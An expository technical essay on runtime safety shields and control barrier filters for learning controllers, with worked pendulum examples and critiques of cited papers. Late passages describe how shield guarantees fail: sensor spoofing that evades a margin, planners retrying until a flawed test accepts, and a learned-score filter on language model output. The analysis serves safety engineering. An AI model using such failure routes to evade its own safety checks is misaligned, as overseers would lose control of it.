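The teacher needs a model accurate enough to keep the machine safe. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) instead learn the model while the shield is running. They assume the designer already has a linear backup controller and a set that is invariant under it, so the designer must still know something about the machine.

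Their switching test extends Bastani's simulated escapes to uncertain models. For each future period, it predicts an ellipsoid of likely states rather than a single state, first under the network's command and then under the backup controller. The shield accepts the command if every ellipsoid lies within the machine's limits and the last one lies within the invariant set.

Each accepted command is meant to have at most a small probability ε of leading to a state from which the backup fails. Over T steps, these probabilities add up to at most εT. In a test on a simulated hopping robot, ε was 0.0001 and T was 1,000, which gives a safety probability of at least 90%. This bound holds only if the Gaussian process is well calibrated.

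Calculating ellipsoids takes much less computation than simulating many random escapes. Certifying a risk of 0.0001 with 99% confidence would take about 46,000 simulations per decision. For a pole on a cart and a horizon of 40 steps, even 5,000 simulations took about 17 times as long as calculating the ellipsoids.

However, the ellipsoids are too small for the stated bound. Goodall and Belardinelli set the ellipsoids' size using the normal distribution of a single variable, which gives 3.72 standard deviations for ε = 0.0001. With four state variables, an ellipsoid of that size contains only 99.2% of the probability, not the required 99.99%. The proof also assumes that the predictions are normally distributed. In one obstacle task, the predictions failed a normality test at 13 of 21 steps, though the deviations were small.

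The measured results were better than the bound. The table shows the reward at the end of training, averaged over five runs, with the measured safety probability in brackets. The exact-model shield is a later version of Bastani's. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian have no shield and limit only the expected cost, as in the work of Chow and colleagues.

| Simulated task | Shield with learned model | Shield with exact model | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
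|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart, moving at a set speed | 30.7 (100%) | 65.1 (100%) | 152.0 (98.0%) | 171.0 (81.1%) |
| Car on a hill | 91.3 (100%) | 81.2 (100%) | −30.4 (99.5%) | 73.2 (88.4%) |
| Harder obstacle course | 22.9 (100%) | 20.2 (100%) | 15.3 (93.9%) | 34.2 (0%) |
| Hopping robot | 1,000 (100%) | 1,000 (100%) | 1,005 (97.6%) | 624 (0%) |

The shield with the learned model was safe at the end of training in all ten tasks that Goodall and Belardinelli tried. On the moving cart, the controller lost most of its reward by staying safe. They tested the exact-model shield under easier conditions, without random disturbances or sensor noise.

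Early in training, the shield let some violations through because the Gaussian process had too little data to estimate its own errors. The figures for the end of training don't include these violations. On a real machine, the designer would need a more conservative shield for this period, or enough safe measurements to calibrate the model first.

On the hopping robot, the shield intervened at every step, so the backup controller chose every action. The reward of 1,000 was only for staying upright throughout a run. A perfect safety record therefore does not show that a learner can do anything useful under the shield. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute the constant intervention to the quality of the backup and the size of its invariant set.

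### What should the learner be told?

When a shield changes a command, the training program can record either the command the network proposed or the one the motor received. In the earlier pendulum example, the network proposes a torque of 0.5 at the energy limit and the correcting shield applies 0.08. If the program records 0.5, it will train the network as though that torque were harmless at the limit.

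That conclusion is correct for the pendulum and shield together, so recording the proposed command is reasonable if the shield will always be present. In Perkins and Barto's work on the robot arm, the learner similarly estimated the value of each controller with its override included. If the network may later run alone, or if the program is also learning a model of the machine, the program has to record the applied torque of 0.08. Goodall and Belardinelli record the applied command, and the teacher's corrections to the student's data serve the same purpose.

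Even then, the reward may not lead the learner to change its proposal. A network that proposes a torque of 0.08 and one that proposes 0.5 produce the same motion under the shield and earn the same reward. Penalising the difference between proposed and applied torque would give the first network a higher reward. But a large penalty could keep the learner away from useful states near the limit, where the shield intervenes more often.

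The learner can also discover unsafe actions in simulation. Goodall and Belardinelli train their network without the shield, on short motions simulated with the Gaussian process. If a simulated motion becomes unsafe, it ends and earns no further reward, so the network learns which actions to avoid while the real machine remains protected.

### What happens without the shield?

Goodall and Belardinelli also ran their trained networks without the shield and found them still unsafe, although the training had discouraged unsafe motions. Only the shield had prevented violations. The two pendulum networks, which perform the same under the shield, show how this can happen. Without it, the network that proposes 0.08 holds the energy steady at that moment, while the one that proposes 0.5 immediately breaks the limit.

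A learner may also lack experience of states beyond the limit, because the shield kept it out of them. If a push takes the machine into such a state after the shield is removed, the network has to act on estimates unsupported by real data.

Adding a shield only after training can cause the opposite problem, because the network has not learned to work within the limits. In the maze tests by Zhang and colleagues, networks trained with energy limits were more reliable on the real arm than one given a filter only after training. The tests were few, but they support training with the same limits the machine will have in use.

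## What makes the guarantee fail?

A shield's guarantee can fail when the real machine violates an assumption in the proof. The proof assumes that the model is accurate, the shield acts continuously, the motor can deliver a safe torque and the sensors measure the state correctly. The guarantee covers only the limits that designers specified, and it does not ensure that the machine will finish its task. Designers can fix many of these weaknesses, usually by accepting a smaller safe set or a less useful machine.

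### Errors in the model

A shield calculates dV/dt from a model. Suppose the state's true rate of change differs from the model's by a vector e of length at most δ. By the chain rule,

true dV/dt = model's dV/dt + ∇V·e ≤ model's dV/dt + |∇V|δ.

An error of a given size therefore matters most where V is steep. The standard fix is to subtract the error's worst-case effect, |∇V|δ, from the correcting shield's limit, so the condition s·u ≤ r becomes s·u ≤ r − |∇V|δ.

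Suppose an unmodelled torque of up to 0.05 acts on the pendulum, adding energy at a rate of at most 0.05|ω|. At the energy limit with ω = 0.8, the largest permitted torque falls from 0.08 to 0.03. Below a speed of 0.5 it becomes negative, so the motor has to brake, and turning the motor off is no longer a sufficient backup at the limit.

A designer who knows the size of the error but not that it acts as a torque has to use the full margin |∇E|δ. At the top of a 60-degree swing, |∇E| is 0.87 and the margin is 0.043. No torque can change the energy at that instant, so the condition becomes 0.043 ≤ 0 and the shield rules out every torque.

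The margin is also hard to choose. Cirrincione and Fagiolini estimate that |∇V| for their learned function could reach about 600, so the margin of 0.5 they tested would cover model errors only up to about 0.0008. Yet even this margin turned a 41% improvement in tracking into a 6% loss. δ also has to bound the largest error anywhere in the region, while training measures an average error. For example, a network can fit friction well at most speeds but badly near standstill.

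Cirrincione and Fagiolini suggest adjusting the margin as the measured training error changes, but an average is not a bound. They also suggest raising the decay rate from α to α + |∇V|δ. The true rate then satisfies

dV/dt ≤ −αV + |∇V|δ(1 − V),

which guarantees the original decay rate only where V is at least 1. Closer to the equilibrium, the model error can still outweigh the decay.

Alternatively, the designer can omit the margin and calculate how far the machine may overshoot. If |∇h| is at most L, the barrier function satisfies dh/dt ≥ −αh − Lδ, so h cannot fall below −Lδ/α. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and α = 2, the bound is −0.025, and the designer can tighten the limit by 0.025. This works only if the condition also has a solution slightly outside the safe set, which is not true of the pendulum at the top of its swing.

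### Time between samples

When the pendulum is at rest at 60 degrees, its energy is exactly 0.5 and the barrier condition is 0 × u ≤ 0, which every torque satisfies. A continuously acting shield would correct the torque as soon as the pendulum moved, but a digital shield holds its command until the next reading.

If the network outputs a torque of 5 and the shield passes it on for 0.05 units of time, the pendulum accelerates outwards at 5 − 0.87 = 4.13. It reaches a speed of 0.21, and its energy rises to about 0.526. Even if the motor then turns off, the pendulum swings to nearly 62 degrees. A torque of 5 towards the bottom raises the energy more, to 0.537, because gravity acts in the same direction.

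*Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Invalid Relative Degree Assumptions* (Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig, 2024) calls a filter inactive at a state where its condition rules out none of the inputs the motor can deliver. The relative degree is the number of times one has to differentiate h before the input appears. Designers usually assume that it is one at every state. This cannot be true for a smooth h with a bounded safe set, because h has a maximum inside the set and its gradient is zero there. The maximum is harmless because it is far from the boundary. The dangerous states are on the boundary, and for the pendulum these are the two points where the curve E = 0.5 crosses ω = 0.

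A filter can also be too weak near such states. At E = 0.49 and a speed of 0.001, the pendulum's barrier condition with α = 1 allows a torque of 10. Brunke and colleagues illustrate both cases with a point mass driven by a force inside an elliptical safe set. With a control period of 0.75 seconds, the mass can leave the set from a state where the filter is inactive or from one where the filter permits a large force.

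They fix this by enforcing several barrier functions at once, chosen so that the filter does not become inactive. On a real quadrotor, a single barrier function led to chattering and violations of the safe set, while their filter kept the aircraft inside it. For the pendulum, the designer could add the limit E + 0.05ω sin θ ≤ 0.5. At rest at 60 degrees, this limits the outward torque to 0.87, which just balances gravity. The new limit still does not restrict torque towards the bottom, so the designer would need a further constraint.

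A sampled-data margin deals with the motion between readings directly. In one theorem that Brunke and colleagues use, the designer first builds a controller for the smaller set h ≥ d. The original set then stays invariant if the state never moves further between readings than

αd/(KM),

where K bounds how quickly the command changes with the state, and M bounds the input's effect on dh/dt. With α = K = M = 1 and d = 0.05, the state may move by 0.05. If the command changes sharply near the limit, K is large and the readings have to be very frequent. If the command can jump, as the pendulum's can at the top of its swing, no finite K exists and the theorem does not apply. Brunke and colleagues point out that a designer can avoid this assumption by tightening the barrier condition according to the sampling time and the dynamics.

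The switching test from the pendulum's first shield is a margin of this kind. With torques of up to 5, the speed can change by at most 0.3 in one period, so the shield accepts a torque if

E + 0.05(ωu + 0.3|u|) ≤ 0.5.

The shield accepts only zero torque when the pendulum is at rest at 60 degrees, but accepts up to 1 in either direction when it is at rest at 59 degrees, where E is 0.485. Halving the control period would raise this to 4, because the pendulum would have half the time to gain speed and half the time to gain energy from that speed. To keep the margin, the designer must therefore either accept less freedom near the limit or use a faster computer.

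### When no allowed action exists

The filter checks the barrier condition only at the present instant, so it can approve a series of inputs that leads to a state where it can approve none. Jäger and colleagues name input limits, conflicting constraints and robust margins as causes. The margin at the top of the pendulum's swing was an example of the last.

Motor limits cause the same problem. The barrier that limits the pendulum's angle through its kinetic energy allows a speed of 1.45 at the bottom, but only if the motor can brake with a torque of 0.86. If the motor can deliver only 0.3, no available torque satisfies the condition. The pendulum then swings to about 66 degrees, past its limit of 60, even if the motor brakes as hard as it can.

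Constraints that are reasonable individually can also conflict. Suppose a robot in a corridor has to keep its distance from two people approaching from opposite sides. One constraint requires it to move right at 0.5 metres per second or faster, and the other requires it to move left at least as fast. A common way to keep the quadratic program solvable is to allow each constraint to be violated by an amount w, with a penalty proportional to w². If the penalties are equal, the robot stands still and violates each constraint by 0.5 metres per second. The program now always has a solution, but the robot is no longer guaranteed to keep its distance from either person.

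A designer can rule out these failures by choosing a safe set in which some available input always satisfies every condition. The pendulum's energy limit has this property if the model is exact, since turning the motor off never raises the energy. Requiring this property makes the set smaller, because it has to leave out states from which only strong braking would keep the machine safe.

A command that the filter computes too late can be as harmful as no command. Jäger and colleagues note that if the input enters the dynamics nonlinearly, the filter may have to solve a nonconvex program, and it is hard to guarantee a solution within one control period. Such a filter needs a backup command ready before the calculation starts.

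### Safe but stuck

A shield can keep its guarantee and still stop the machine short of its goal. Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, study a quadratic program that enforces a barrier condition strictly but allows a Lyapunov function V to decrease more slowly than required, or even to rise, at a penalty. Their example is a point in the plane with x' = u. Its target is the origin, its obstacle is a circle of radius 1.5 around (0, 3), and its Lyapunov function is

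V = 3x₁² + ½x₂².

The point gets stuck on top of the obstacle, at (0, 4.5). Moving down would lower V but is forbidden, so the point has to go around by moving sideways along the circle. A small sideways step of length ξ adds 3ξ² to V through x₁. The step also takes the point down by ξ²/3 as the circle curves, which lowers V by 4.5 × ξ²/3 = 1.5ξ². V rises by 1.5ξ² overall, so the controller moves the point back to the top. With the round function V = ½x₁² + ½x₂², the same step would lower V by ξ², and the point would slide around the obstacle. Whether the point gets stuck therefore depends on the shape of V relative to the obstacle.

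This stuck state is asymptotically stable, so motions that start elsewhere can also end there. In the simulations, even a motion that started at (4, 4), well away from the obstacle, did not reach the origin. Increasing the penalty for a slow decrease in V does not help, because at (0, 4.5) the best permitted input is zero whatever the penalty. *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (2021) characterises where all such equilibria occur for general systems that are linear in the input, and proposes a modified program.

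Reis and colleagues free the point by rotating V. Their controller stores a rotation angle as an additional variable, and a third constraint turns V near the obstacle so that V's gradient never lines up with the gradient of the barrier function. In simulations of this point and of two nonlinear systems, every plotted motion reached the origin. They prove that no equilibria remain on the obstacle's boundary, but not that every motion reaches the target. Their theorem requires a convex barrier function and a V that is not round.

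### A shield that intervenes most of the time

The learned system on the seven-joint arm had a related problem. After Cirrincione and Fagiolini resumed training with a partly trained V, the shield intervened in about 70% of steps, compared with 36% after training from scratch.

A companion paper, *Temporal Attention for Adaptive Control of Euler-Lagrange Systems with Unobservable Memory* (Cirrincione and Fagiolini, 2026), proposes a remedy in which the network sets the gains of a conventional controller instead of outputting torques. These gains determine how strongly the motors respond to each error. In the paper's model, the torque is linear in the gains, so the condition dV/dt ≤ −αV is also linear in them, and the permitted gains at each state form a convex set. Training penalises gains outside this set, and a runtime correction moves any that are still outside into it.

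The paper proves that the shield never intervenes once training has reached its optimum. This is nearly true by definition, because the optimum has to satisfy the shield's condition at almost every state. The proof also assumes that some permitted gains always exist. The paper claims that before training reaches the optimum, the intervention rate is at most a constant times the average distance between the network's gains and the permitted set. This does not follow, because a network whose gains are 0.001 outside the set at every step has an average distance of only 0.001, yet the shield intervenes at every step.

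The experiments also do not show whether gain-setting reduces interventions on a larger arm, because they use a two-joint arm and report tracking errors, not intervention rates. The simulated friction has a memory that fades over a set time, and the network sets the gains from a short stretch of recent motion. Compared with fixed gains, the network reduced the tracking error by 51% when the memory lasted one second and by 55% when it lasted two. At five seconds the average reduction was 32%, and several of the ten training runs failed. Gain-setting may well reduce interventions on a larger arm, but training V and the network from scratch is so far the only remedy with a measured effect on the intervention rate.

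### When the shield does not know the state

The friction in that experiment depends on an internal state that no sensor measures, so a shield that calculates dV/dt only from the current angles and speeds can miscalculate it even with perfect sensors. With ordinary sensors, the angles and speeds are uncertain too.

A measurement-robust barrier requires the condition to hold at every state consistent with the measurement. If the pendulum's speed sensor may read up to 0.05 too high or too low, the highest measured speed the shield can allow at the bottom falls from 1 to 0.95. At the top of a swing, a measured speed of zero could mean any speed from −0.05 to 0.05. If the highest possible energy is 0.45 and α is 1, the torque may be at most about 1 in either direction. The margin for sensor error therefore shrinks the safe set, but it also keeps the filter active at the top of the swing, where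 a shield that took the measurement as exact would allow any torque.

No margin helps if two situations look alike and require different actions. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove a limit that applies to every shield. Suppose a robot's camera looks through fog at a path that is either clear or blocked. Let q be the probability that the shield lets the robot go when the path is clear, and p the probability that it does so when the path is blocked. Let D be the largest difference between the two situations in the probability of any event that the shield could observe. "The shield lets the robot go" is such an event, so

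q − p ≤ D.

If the images are equally likely in both situations, D is zero. A shield that makes the dangerous mistake at most 1% of the time then lets the robot go at most 1% of the time when the path is clear. With D = 0.3, this limit rises to 31%. Only more informative measurements can raise it further, for instance from a second sensor or from moving to get a better view.

The risk of a mistake also adds up over time. A shield that checks 60 commands per second makes 216,000 decisions in an hour. If the total risk is bounded by summing the risks of the separate decisions, keeping it below 1% requires each decision to have a risk of at most about 5 × 10⁻⁸. Wan and colleagues describe a less demanding approach. The state estimator produces a set of possible states at each step, and with 99% probability these sets contain the true state throughout the hour. The shield accepts only actions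 that are safe for every state in the current set. If the rest of the design is sound, all the risk comes from the estimator.

The guarantee can also fail when a planner keeps making proposals until one passes. Suppose a statistical test wrongly accepts 5% of unsafe actions. If all the proposals are unsafe and the errors are independent, the test has a 40% chance of accepting at least one of the first ten and a 92% chance of accepting at least one of the first 50. Many planners try again after a rejection, so this can happen even if the planner isn't malicious. Wan and colleagues show that the guarantee is independent of the planner only if the shield controls the probability that its set of permitted actions contains any unsafe action. The half-space of actions permitted by a correcting shield meets this requirement when the state and the model are exact.

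An attacker can produce sensor errors larger than any margin. If someone makes the pendulum's speed sensor read 20% low, a true speed of 1.2 at the bottom appears as 0.96. The shield calculates an energy of 0.46 and detects no violation, but the true energy is 0.72. Comparing the readings with the model's predictions, as the monitor in *RSimplex* does, can expose a crude attack. However, the guarantee in *RSimplex* assumes working sensors, and an attacker who knows the model can send false readings that match its predictions.

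### Harms that are hard to write down

All these repairs assume that someone has already defined the safe set. This is harder when the harm depends on how the machine moves and not only on where it is. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, consider limits on speed, acceleration and jerk, which is the rate at which acceleration changes. They work with models that have finitely many positions. On such a grid, with one unit of time per step, the acceleration is

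s(t) − 2s(t − 1) + s(t − 2),

where s is the position. To check a proposed next position against an acceleration limit, the shield therefore needs the current position and the one before it. In general, a limit on the k-th derivative takes the last k positions, and Cano and colleagues prove that fewer are not always enough.

This memory requires a lot of computation at design time. With 100 positions, a jerk limit gives the program up to a million histories to examine. Cano and colleagues reduce the work by enforcing the speed limit first, then the acceleration limit, and discarding at each stage the histories that already break a limit. Their method still requires someone to specify the limits as numbers.

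Some harms, such as spilling the contents of an open bag, are easy to recognise in a picture but hard to express as angles and speeds. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) address such harms by training a world model, a network that compresses camera images into an internal state and predicts how an action will change it. A classifier marks the internal states that represent a failure, and a second learned function estimates which states still allow the robot to avoid failure. In experiments with a real Franka arm, the resulting filter helped prevent spills, including when a person controlled the arm.

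The filter's safe set is only as accurate as the internal state. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey *Towards Safe World Models* that such a state may compress or blur information about hazards. A model that predicts rewards can represent two situations identically even when they differ in which actions are safe. If the internal state has lost the position of a hidden obstacle, the planner may choose a path through it. A proof for the real robot would need bounds on the world model's prediction error and the classifier's mistakes for every image the camera could produce. The experiments do not provide either bound.

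*CBF-LLM* (Miyaoka and Inoue, 2024) applies a barrier function to the output of a language model. It treats the text written so far as the state and the next token, a word or part of a word, as the input. Another network scores the text, and this score is the barrier function. The filter removes tokens that would lower the score too quickly. In experiments with Llama 3, it steered the text towards the desired property with fewer interventions than a simpler filter.

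Text is easier to control than a machine in one respect. Its dynamics are known exactly, because each step just adds a token. If a permitted token exists at every step, the barrier argument proves that the score never becomes negative, but the text can still be harmful because the score can be wrong. A network learned the score from examples, and it can misjudge text unlike them. The harm may also depend on facts outside the text, such as who reads it and what they intend to do. A score that depends only on the text rates a description of a poison the same whether the reader wants to treat a patient or harm someone.
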